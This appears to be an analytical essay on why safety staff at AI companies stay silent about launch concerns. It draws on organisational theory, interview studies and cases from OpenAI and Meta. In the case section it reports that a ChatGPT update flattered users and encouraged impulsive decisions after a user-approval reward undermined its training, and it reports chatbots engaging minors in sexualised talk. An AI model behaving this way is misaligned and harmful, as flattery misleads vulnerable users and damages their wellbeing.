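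People seem to learn these rules over many years from their dealings with authority, according to Glassenberg's *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012). A new hire may therefore arrive with rules learned from a bad manager at another company. The OpenAI employee on the forum wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google or Amazon tended to bring those companies' cultures with them.

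This limits what a new policy can achieve. In the speaking-up model, Priya speaks as soon as she believes that doing so will harm her less than before. If she is instead following a rule, she may read the policy, believe it, and still not think of the launch meeting as a place to object. She would probably learn more from seeing a colleague object without being harmed, but that requires someone to object first.

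### When everyone waits for someone else

Ines also has to consider what her colleagues think, and she may be wrong about that. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. He called this preference falsification and distinguished it from keeping quiet. Ines's colleagues learn little about her opinion if she says nothing in the meeting, but if she approves the report, they have reason to think she is satisfied, and anyone else with doubts sees one more person who seems to disagree with them.

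Kuran held that people care about the outcome, their reputation, and being true to themselves. The simple speaking-up model leaves out the last of these. If honesty is worth 6 to Ines for its own sake, with a 5% chance of success she gains 5 + 6 = 11 by speaking, more than the 10 she gives up. That would explain why some people object when they expect to lose.

Kuran used the theory to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. So many citizens had hidden their opposition that neither the rulers nor the opponents knew how widespread it was. A tester at an AI company risks far less than a dissident did and can usually find another job, so we should expect some hidden disagreement at AI companies, but not on that scale.

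When people hide their opinions, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group privately reject something but wrongly think that most of the others accept it. The term goes back to psychologist Floyd Allport. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found, for example, that Princeton students were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the typical student was. Similarly, ten testers in a pre-launch meeting could all be uneasy but say nothing, each mistaking the others' silence for confidence.

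An anonymous vote would clear up that misunderstanding. But people who know everyone agrees with them may still wait for someone else to speak first. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but he thought strikes and many other decisions worked the same way.

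The speaking-up model gives one reason why people have thresholds. Suppose Ines has a 5% chance of success if she objects alone, and each colleague who has already objected adds three percentage points. If she has enough to lose that she would object only with a chance above 10%, she would stay silent after one objection, when her chance is 8%, and speak after two, when it is 11%. Her threshold is two objections. If she had less to lose and needed only a chance above 7%, she would speak after one.

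If ten people object to a launch and each has a different threshold from 0 to 9, all ten will speak. The person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 has then heard one objection and speaks too. That makes two objections, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two objections and has heard only one. Nine people keep quiet, although all ten object as strongly as before. An executive would see a lone complainer instead of a revolt. By the figures above, this happens if what just one employee stands to lose by speaking rises from 7 to 10.

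The same sensitivity makes the silence easy to break. If the executive asks any one of the nine for an opinion and gets an honest answer, that makes two objections, and the others then object in turn. Real groups are unlikely to have such evenly spaced thresholds, and a senior researcher's objection may count for more than a new colleague's. Groups are also much less fragile when several people are willing to speak first. Still, the example shows why it's risky to judge how many people object by counting those who say so.

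Having more colleagues can also make people less likely to speak up. If Ines is sure that Omar will ask for the delay, she may leave it to him because her own request would add little. If he leaves it to her for the same reason, nobody asks. A large safety team therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will speak, especially about a problem that everybody can see.

### What is different at an AI developer

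Any company can have frightened staff and managers who dislike bad news. AI developers have further reasons for silence, but the evidence for most of them is thin, and the effects described below are mainly inferred from the theory.

Secrecy between teams is one reason. Developers have good reasons to limit who knows what, since rivals could steal a training method and criminals could use a dangerous test result. But people can respond only to objections they hear. Splitting Granovetter's ten people into two groups of five that can't talk to each other would silence at least five of them, even if no one became more afraid or changed their mind about the launch. The group without the person whose threshold is 0 stays silent. If the even thresholds are in one group and the odd ones in the other, only one person speaks.

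Secrecy towards outsiders also helps keep disagreements unspoken. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, guesses that AI companies have a store of alignment findings they can't publish because the findings are too close to secrets about how they train their models. If so, a tester who feels alone inside the company can't easily ask researchers elsewhere whether they have seen the same problem. This makes it harder to get solid data and to escape pluralistic ignorance.

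Many AI developers also pay their staff partly in shares, often handed over in instalments across several years. An employee who is dismissed could therefore lose future shares as well as a salary. At one time, OpenAI staff who left and refused to promise not to criticise the company risked losing even shares they had already earned. Delaying a release could also lower the value of the shares, so an employee who successfully argues for a delay might lose money. But shares can also give employees a reason to object, since a disaster would make them less valuable, and an employee who has already sold valuable shares can afford to be blunt. Shares probably discourage objections most when the harm would fall on people outside the company and the employee is about to receive another instalment.

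Employees have less to gain from winning an argument if they believe a rival would do worse. Suppose Ines thinks there is an 80% chance that another company will release an equally dangerous model that week, whatever her own company does. A delay would then have only a 20% chance of preventing the harm, so its value to her falls from 100 to 20. If speaking up has a 20% chance of securing the delay, its expected value is only 4.

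The belief may sometimes be true, but it is suspiciously convenient. Staff at several companies can each think their own is the most careful, and most of them must be wrong. *What just happened?*, an essay about the alignment community's mistakes, claims that people inside AI companies reasoned in a highly motivated way about what would have happened without their work, and so deceived themselves and others. That claim is about alignment projects in general and may not apply to staff who stay quiet before a launch. Someone who relies on the argument should at least be able to name the rival and explain why it would release its model on the same date anyway.

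Safety staff may also save their influence for a larger dispute. Suppose Ines expects an argument next year about a far more dangerous model. She values winning it at 1,000 and gives herself a 10% chance, so its expected value is 100. If asking on Thursday for a two-week delay makes her look difficult and lowers that chance to 8%, she loses 20. That brings her total expected loss from asking to 30, so she keeps quiet even though she has a 20% chance of getting the delay.

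Hirschman saw this reasoning in American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. When an organisation does public harm, its members can't escape the harm by leaving, and they may think things would be worse without them. They feel more necessary as the organisation gets worse. He also wrote that the administration gave its doubters a recognised role as dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Ines has some reason to fear that people will stop listening if she objects to every launch.

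But saving influence only makes sense if Ines eventually uses it. There may always be a bigger dispute ahead, and an employee who has never objected may have no influence when it comes. Objecting early and turning out to be right might build more influence than staying quiet. Ines could guard against waiting forever by writing down now which test result or decision would make her speak up.

### Could the silence be a division of labour?

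Silence may also be a reasonable way to organise work, rather than the failure that all of these explanations assume. Ines measures risks, Tomas prepares the launch, and an executive weighs the two. If everyone argued about everything, the company would release nothing and learn little. A capabilities researcher with a vague worry about a filter may keep quiet because she trusts the safety testers to have checked it. Ines may say nothing about the launch date because her report already contains what the executive needs to set it.

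Some staff may have no strong opinion to hide. The OpenAI employee on the forum compared colleagues to people at Amazon, most of whom probably don't hold strong views on the future of delivery drones. The employee argued that for most people a job is just a job, and that no taboo is needed to explain why they don't settle deep philosophical differences with their coworkers. Another participant replied that OpenAI had not always been like this, and that some people with strong views on safety had left after feeling sidelined, while others had refused to join. On this account, staff are indifferent today partly because people who held strong views left.

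A second forum exchange, from 2026, dealt with the idea that the teams can get along by staying out of each other's way. It began under an essay claiming that leading AI companies support safety work only while it requires little sacrifice. One participant, who wrote as a safety researcher at such a company, agreed with much of the essay but thought that good work was still possible. This researcher wrote that capabilities staff hate it when a safety review delays a release, mind much less about giving up 5% of the computing power, and mind even less about a whole safety team doing good work somewhere out of their way.

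The researcher attributed this to capabilities teams being shorter of time than of resources. A team with 5% fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments, but a delay holds up all the work that follows, however many chips the team has. Since 5% of a large company's computing power is a great deal for a safety team, both sides can gain from a trade that gives the safety team the means to do its research and lets the capabilities team keep its schedule.

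A critic replied that this peace lasts only while safety work never slows a release, and that on those terms the company gets good publicity while giving up little. As evidence, the critic cited OpenAI, which promised a team 20% of its computing power for work on controlling highly intelligent AI and later dissolved the team. The researcher answered that a fair trade doesn't require each side to give up what it values most. The researcher agreed that the broken promise was bad, but said it had also hurt OpenAI's reputation, so the company would have done better to promise less or keep its word.

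Neither of them offered data on how capabilities staff feel, and the researcher has an interest in believing that the arrangement works. But their claims are compatible. Much alignment research can go on alongside product work, and a safety team doing such research may have little reason to fight over launch dates. Ines's request is different, because the repair she wants takes two weeks and the launch is on Thursday. Giving another team more computing power would not make up for refusing it.

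OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026 count against the strongest version of the critic's view, since safety concerns did hold up work that the company wanted to do. But alarming test results and a security breach prompted those pauses, so we can learn little from them about what happens to a tester who has only a reasonable doubt and wants more time. Division of labour explains well why people stay silent about matters that someone else is handling, but not why Ines would keep quiet about a problem that only she has noticed.

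### What evidence would separate the explanations

A company could test these explanations by polling its staff anonymously before a launch. It would ask each person whether the release should go ahead, what share of colleagues would give the same answer, and what objections they have. Before seeing the answers, the executive who decides on the launch would list every objection they had already heard. If the division of labour is working, people stayed quiet about objections that reached the executive by another route, so this list should largely match the objections in the poll. Objections that appear only in the poll would show that the division of labour isn't working.

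| Explanation | What the poll would find | What should get people to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or indifference | Few objections | Nothing, as there is little to say |
| Division of labour | Objections the executive already knows | Nothing, as the objections have arrived |
| Fear | Objections new to the executive | Protection from punishment |
| Futility | Objections new to the executive | Reasoned answers and some changed decisions |
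| Pluralistic ignorance | People underestimate how many colleagues object | Publishing the poll's results |
| High thresholds | People know that colleagues object, but still wait | A way for several people to object at once |

The poll alone can't show whether staff stay silent because they are afraid or because they think objecting is futile. To find out, a company could give some teams stronger protection and others a guaranteed written answer to every objection, then compare how many new objections each group raises. If neither change has any effect, staff may be following rules of the kind that Detert and Edmondson described. However, someone who is both afraid and resigned might speak up only if the company makes both changes.

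In a team of ten, a detailed answer about malicious software could reveal that Ines wrote it, so the most frightened people might lie even in the poll. An outside body could collect the answers and report only the totals, but the executive would then learn less about each problem. If the company waits to run the poll until a launch has gone wrong, people who had felt only slightly uneasy may remember having been sure.

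To settle the argument between the researcher and the critic, a company would need to record every request for a delay, including those that managers rejected before they reached an executive. If executives often granted short delays when testers gave good reasons, the critic would be wrong about how much safety work can change. An empty record would be harder to interpret, since testers might have been satisfied or might have given up on asking.

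## What do studies of technology staff show about speaking up?

Most research on this question concerns staff who work on "responsible AI", the industry's name for making AI systems fair, private, transparent and safe. They count as safety staff because they look for harm and try to reduce it, but they are more likely to check whether a model treats women and men alike than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

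Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of these practices, gathered between October 2024 and August 2025. They began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched computer science databases by keyword and looked in others, such as PubMed, for research from other fields. They followed citations to and from each paper until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that were based on interviews, surveys or other studies of people in industry, and left out papers that only tested software.

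Researchers held interviews in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 people per study, and ran surveys in 28. Only two studies included a controlled experiment. The review is therefore a good guide to what staff say about their work, but it can't show much about what would change if a company treated them differently. All nine of its authors had themselves published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research.

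### Too few people and too little time

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed, because companies assign engineers and data scientists to building models first. Even managers who do responsible AI work themselves often give new posts to product development. Dedicated jobs became more common in 2024 and 2025, but staff still reported a large gap between their teams and the ones building models. Many work beyond their job descriptions to make up for it, and some burn out.

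Responsible AI staff are also short of time, because they usually have to fit their tests into a schedule set by product teams and model developers. Some said they could only check for bias superficially. When the schedule is too short for proper testing, a tester has less evidence to justify asking for a delay.

People who argue for responsible AI work often meet resistance from leadership when that work would cost money or delay a launch. This finding is the closest to Ines's request for two more weeks, but Deng and colleagues cite only six studies for it. The figure of 120 is also a count of papers, not companies, so the same few large firms could appear in many of them. Researchers who read one another's work may also ask similar questions.

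Some things have improved. Before about 2022, responsible AI work often depended on individuals who pushed for it on their own initiative. Since then, more companies have created official posts for it and introduced mandatory documents and pre-release reviews. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought people in the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Staff in other studies feared that the new procedures would become box-ticking because they had too little time to do them properly.

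Some of those who stayed in responsible AI said that many colleagues had avoided the field for these reasons and chosen work with better resources. This form of exit could remove critics from a product team without anyone resigning from the company.

The review also covers data annotators, whom companies rarely think of as staff. They label the examples that models learn from, often for an outside contractor. They may notice early that their instructions build in a bias, but they have few ways to tell the AI team. This can keep them silent even when they aren't afraid and haven't weighed whether to speak up.

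### From volunteers to official teams

Three interview studies cover this work as it changed from a voluntary effort into a job. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people when many companies were just starting it. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed mainly staff with official ethics roles. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, examined whether such staff could change products. In each study, the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Deng and colleagues' review draws on the first two studies but doesn't cite the third, so the third adds to the review's evidence.

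| Study | Interviews | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | People at 19 organisations, 21 of them in the United States | Personal contacts and recommendations |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, plus about 40 hours at talks and events in 2022 | Mostly current or former ethics staff; four worked in machine learning without that focus | A list of people in the field, recommendations and LinkedIn |
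| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, from February to July 2023 | Engineers, managers and researchers working on AI ethics at eight companies, all in the United States | LinkedIn, personal contacts, online groups and recommendations |

In 2019, more than half of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 of the 26 did it as volunteers on top of their normal jobs. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Many said colleagues could treat the subject as a "taboo topic". One recalled people responding to questions about unfair algorithms by asking whose job it was.

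Volunteers sometimes investigated possible bias in a model already on its way to release. In several cases, the company created a full-time team because of their results. But some volunteers risked their careers, and many had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. In terms of the speaking-up model, they bore the personal consequences while the company got most of the benefit.

They also had to find their own ways of being heard. One person took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Such methods favour people who know whom to approach and how to alarm them, so a new employee with an equally good objection might not be heard.

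### Launches, metrics and softened objections

By 2023, many companies had official ethics staff, and product teams were mostly friendly to them. But in a study that year, Ali and colleagues found that this friendliness often ended when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for fixes, and their own leaders expected frequent launches. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

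Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were hardest to make. One interviewee thought an early conversation would prevent most of the anger, and others who had joined projects at the design stage described good experiences. Part of the conflict may therefore come from timing. A company could reduce that part by starting reviews earlier, without deciding which team has the right priorities. Earlier reviews would not help with a fault like the one Ines found, which may appear only when the model is nearly finished.

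Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to express their concerns in those terms. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that the product's harm outweighed the loss from slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. People who wanted caution had to prove their case, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to helping them do so.

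Product teams also had a reasonable complaint. When ethics staff recommended software for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer, so even engineers who were willing to fix a problem could not tell when they had fixed it.

Many ethics staff changed how they described their concerns. A participant whom Ali and colleagues call Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered instead to help them make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff used the same tactic and also appealed to legal risk. The most effective argument was usually that a law required the change, and one participant said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives.

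Presenting an ethical objection as a quality problem often gets results, but it can hide what the person objecting thinks. If a tester believes that a product would treat some users unjustly but reports only a quality problem, an executive may weigh it against other quality problems and put it off. The executive can't respond to the concern about injustice because the tester didn't raise it.

Some concerns couldn't be translated at all. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that without a near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way" to start work that would seriously hurt a product's results. Staff sometimes narrowed their requests before making them because they expected product teams to refuse, which is some of the clearest evidence of suppressed disagreement in the three studies. If Ines wants two weeks but asks for two days, the executive may agree and believe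 he has given her everything she wanted.

Frequent reorganisations made speaking up even harder. The intern had three bosses in three months, and other ethics staff lost contacts they had spent a long time building. When staff raise objections through personal relationships, a reorganisation can block those objections even if nobody intends it to.

### Decisions made without the ethics team

Some objections couldn't influence a decision because product teams didn't ask for them. Four of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described product teams that made ethical decisions on their own. Sometimes the cause was poor organisation. In other cases the product team resented outsiders telling it what was right for its platform and believed, plausibly, that it understood the system best. But these teams' repairs sometimes missed the cause of the problem, and ethics staff had to redo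 them. Another participant said that product teams occasionally kept release dates secret, which left no time to negotiate over what to fix.

One applied scientist described being denied a realistic way to test a product. The connection available to the ethics staff behaved differently from the version customers would use, so they had to write their own programs to collect the product's answers. On another project, the scientist's team joined three months before an important launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

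Both of these serious complaints come from the same person, who also supplied several of the study's other vivid examples. They show that such things can happen at a company with official review procedures, but not how often they happen.

The same scientist described an open disagreement that ended in a compromise. The ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team thought the feature was too exciting to give up, so it kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Two participants said that people inside the company knew before release about some of the faults in generative AI products that later made the news, but those who decided on the launch had given the repairs a low priority. An embarrassing launch is therefore weak evidence that staff kept quiet.

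Ali and colleagues spoke to a director at a large technology company who had never felt the need to consult its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up, but academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances are weak evidence, but they suggest that managers may hear few objections because they never meet the people who have them.

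Ethics staff often knew little about what happened to their findings. Twelve of Ahlawat's 26 participants had limited insight into how product teams made their final decisions. Without that knowledge, a tester can't tell whether her last objection failed because it was weak, because something else mattered more, or because nobody read it.

### What people thought it would cost them

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed often saw speaking up as a personal risk. Managers assessed staff on launches and business results, so an employee who delayed a product could hurt their own and their colleagues' chances of promotion. One interviewee said that being very loud about slowing down was risky because the normal process had no place for it.

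A participant whom the researchers call Dave had started AI ethics work at his previous company. He left before he had a particular launch to criticise, because he expected to discover a serious problem one day just before or after a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. He also thought that people in such jobs were often too junior to tell a team to cancel its product.

Participants thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Her case seems to have worked like the second-hand stories Morrison and Milliken described, because people at other companies treated it as a warning of what could happen to them.

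These accounts are good evidence that staff were afraid, but they don't establish how often companies punished anyone. The researchers had no personnel records and didn't compare the careers of people who objected with those of people who didn't. People's behavior toward the researchers is stronger evidence of fear than their accounts. Four of the 25 refused to let Ali and colleagues record them because the subject was sensitive and they might lose their jobs, even though the researchers had promised to change their names.

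Ethics staff also had reasons to worry that had little to do with their objections. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after taking part. Others knew that companies short of money might treat their whole team as optional. Someone in that position may avoid annoying even a product manager who has never threatened anybody.

### Staff at the leading AI companies

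It is uncertain how much of this applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deng and colleagues found that most studies up to August 2025 dealt with older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify. They called for research inside the companies that build the most powerful models.

In March 2024, TIME covered a report on the dangers of advanced AI that the US State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy. The consultants had spoken to more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies. According to TIME, many safety staff worried that bad incentives were driving their executives' decisions, and one employee thought their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down.

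These concerns resemble what ethics staff elsewhere told researchers. But they weren't gathered through a survey, so they don't show what share of employees had none. Someone who confided in a consultant may also have told their boss the same thing, so the testimony doesn't show that the disagreement was suppressed.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports company insiders who want to raise concerns, has surveyed laboratory staff too, but it is unclear whether it has published the results. Field and colleagues interviewed researchers at leading companies, but not about objections to a launch.

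### Who took part, and who didn't

People with grievances against their employer may be more willing than others to give an hour-long interview. The effect could be large, because Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. But many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and some of them may have had worse experiences than the people who took part. The sample could therefore exaggerate how common bad experiences are and still miss some of the most serious ones.

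All three groups of researchers also asked participants to recommend other participants, and people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. Because the interviews were anonymous, we can't rule out that some people took part in more than one study. The similar findings across the three studies are encouraging, but they aren't independent confirmations.

Nearly all the interviewees worked on ethics or fairness, and it isn't obvious whether staff who study catastrophic risks have an easier or harder time. They would probably find a demand for hard numbers even more difficult to meet, because a company can measure whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of users than another, but can't count catastrophes that haven't happened. On the other hand, rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can stop a release, which is more power than most of the ethics staff had.

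The studies include few interviews with capabilities staff, which is a larger gap. Ethics staff can report that a product manager resisted a delay, but they may not know what the manager was weighing against it. The manager might say that he had already postponed the launch twice, or that the testers had changed their minds about what counted as a pass. Capabilities staff may also have doubts about safety that they never mention. The researchers mostly looked for people whose job was to raise problems, so their samples are poorly suited to studying people who notice a problem and decide that it isn't their place to say so. The volunteers in the 2019 interviews come closest to this group, but they had already chosen to speak.

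### Which explanations for silence have support?

The interviews support both beliefs that Morrison and Milliken thought would keep staff quiet. Dave's departure and the refusals to be recorded fit the belief that speaking up is dangerous. The narrowed requests fit the belief that it is futile, and they suggest that people who don't expect to get what they want may ask for less instead of saying nothing.

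Some evidence also supports the more innocent explanation that silence reflects a division of labour. At least nine participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study saw their main contribution as giving product teams good information and leaving the final choice to them. Even the applied scientist with so many complaints thought product managers should decide, because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. Some participants may have come to this view only because they had no power to decide anything. An interviewer would find it hard to tell that resignation from real agreement, and the participants themselves might too.

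These three studies don't test other explanations. Interviews with scattered individuals can't show whether people wait for others to object first, and they can't detect pluralistic ignorance, which would require polling a whole team. They are also poorly suited to finding the unexamined rules that Detert and Edmondson described, because someone who has never considered objecting in a meeting is unlikely to bring it up.

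The three studies also did not measure whether owning company shares, or believing that a rival would release the same product anyway, kept people quiet. None of them followed a set of launches and counted the objections that staff raised, softened or kept to themselves. We therefore know several reasons why someone like Ines might approve a report she disagrees with, but not how often this happens.

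## How have safety objections fared when a release was due?

The evidence on actual launches consists of individual cases that journalists, a court or the companies themselves made public. We can compare them by who objected, what evidence they had, who decided, and what happened next. Each company's own account also matters, especially where the objectors spoke anonymously.

### A week to test GPT‑4o

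OpenAI's launch of GPT‑4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. In July, the Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers squeezed them into a single week despite complaints from employees.

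The employees were complaining about the procedure, not a danger they had found, and many expected GPT‑4o to pass. They said a week was too short to do the work properly, which could be true whether or not the model was safe.

A representative of the team that ran the tests gave the newspaper a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but said this wasn't the best way to do it. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners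 and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. The company promised to allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, because it meant an alarming result would not have forced OpenAI to choose between its launch date and its safety rules. But it only helped if the result was clearly alarming. A problem that took two weeks to understand would not have triggered the plan, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, the committee that reviews test results, that it would have little time to analyse them.

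The serious trouble GPT‑4o caused a year later doesn't prove that the employees were right. It came from updates made after its release that led the model to flatter its users, while the rushed tests dealt with catastrophic risks. The Post's article names no danger that a longer test would have revealed. Still, when a model that everyone expects to pass a hurried test does pass, the company hasn't learned whether that test would catch a dangerous model.

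### The ChatGPT update that felt off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

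OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the company compares the results. Staff came to call the best performer HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day.

Before release, HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length to catch problems that other tests miss. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to them. It pushed too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

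The two accounts differ over how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, though some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team identified the problem in its own channel but the people who decided on the release heard only that something felt wrong, and overruled that vaguer objection.

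OpenAI wrote that the update had good test results, but that it had to decide whether to hold it back because of testers' subjective impressions. It said it went ahead because users liked the model. It didn't name the person who decided. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

OpenAI treated users' approval in the A/B test as a sign that the training had worked. That approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win it. The update's training included a new reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

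Suppose 90% of flattering updates would win such a test, compared with 60% of other updates. A win would then multiply the odds that an update is flattering by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were looking for problems that user ratings could hide. None of the other launch tests measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

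The decision was easier to defend at the time. The measurements looked good, and the testers had none of their own to counter them. A company that held back every update somebody found slightly off might release very few. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If that had happened often, their doubts about HH deserved less weight.

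Users began to complain right away. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The company said the release was "the wrong call" and changed its launch rules. It had previously used tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, not to block launches. Under the new rules, deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

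The new rules made testers' doubts a formal part of the decision, but people at OpenAI still had to decide how much flattery was too much. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, which it described as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI chose GG over earlier versions because it was better at maths, science and coding.

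Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, and we can't tell how many would have happened with a less flattering chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5, which outside experts found safer for people in distress. By October, Turley was telling all staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and his message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

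### Meta's companion chatbots

The objectors at Meta were much more senior. The company released companion chatbots in early 2024, when New Mexico's attorney general was already suing it over harm to children. Through the lawsuit, he obtained internal emails and messages that became public in January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report published by DZRH News, describes them.

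In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he didn't think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that play characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them, because they sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and expected a public backlash.

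Sinha and Davis objected that the product would be wrong even if it worked exactly as intended, so more testing could not have settled the matter. Clegg's argument also included a forecast, which events could confirm or refute.

The state alleges that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drove the company to reject its safety staff's recommendations. Judging by the documents, he accepted one objection and overruled others. According to a message from February 2024, Zuckerberg believed that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least its younger teenage users, and that adults shouldn't be able to use under-18 characters for romance. Sinha and Davis wanted the same limit on adults. But he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", according to a summary of a meeting that month. In March, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots,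 and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

All of this evidence is second-hand, because the documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote. One of the employees said managers in the AI division had cited a decision by Zuckerberg when they refused parental controls. The managers may have reported his decision correctly, or used his name to end an argument. A Meta spokesman said the state had cherry-picked documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters.

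If he did give that direction, staff don't seem to have carried it out fully. The Wall Street Journal found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's official guidelines allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta said this was an error that it was correcting. An executive can accept an objection and the product can still stay the same if nobody checks that it changes.

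Meta also tested its chatbots at some point. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, an expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, not the average, and it is relevant to the decisions of early 2024 only if Meta had run the tests by then.

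In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. In March a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for misleading young users about the risks of its platforms, and in August a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm. Both sums concern Facebook and Instagram much more than the chatbots. But the judge's ruling, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, 2026), also orders Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults there may not use a chatbot to simulate such an interaction with a minor, which is close to what Sinha and Davis wanted in January 2024.

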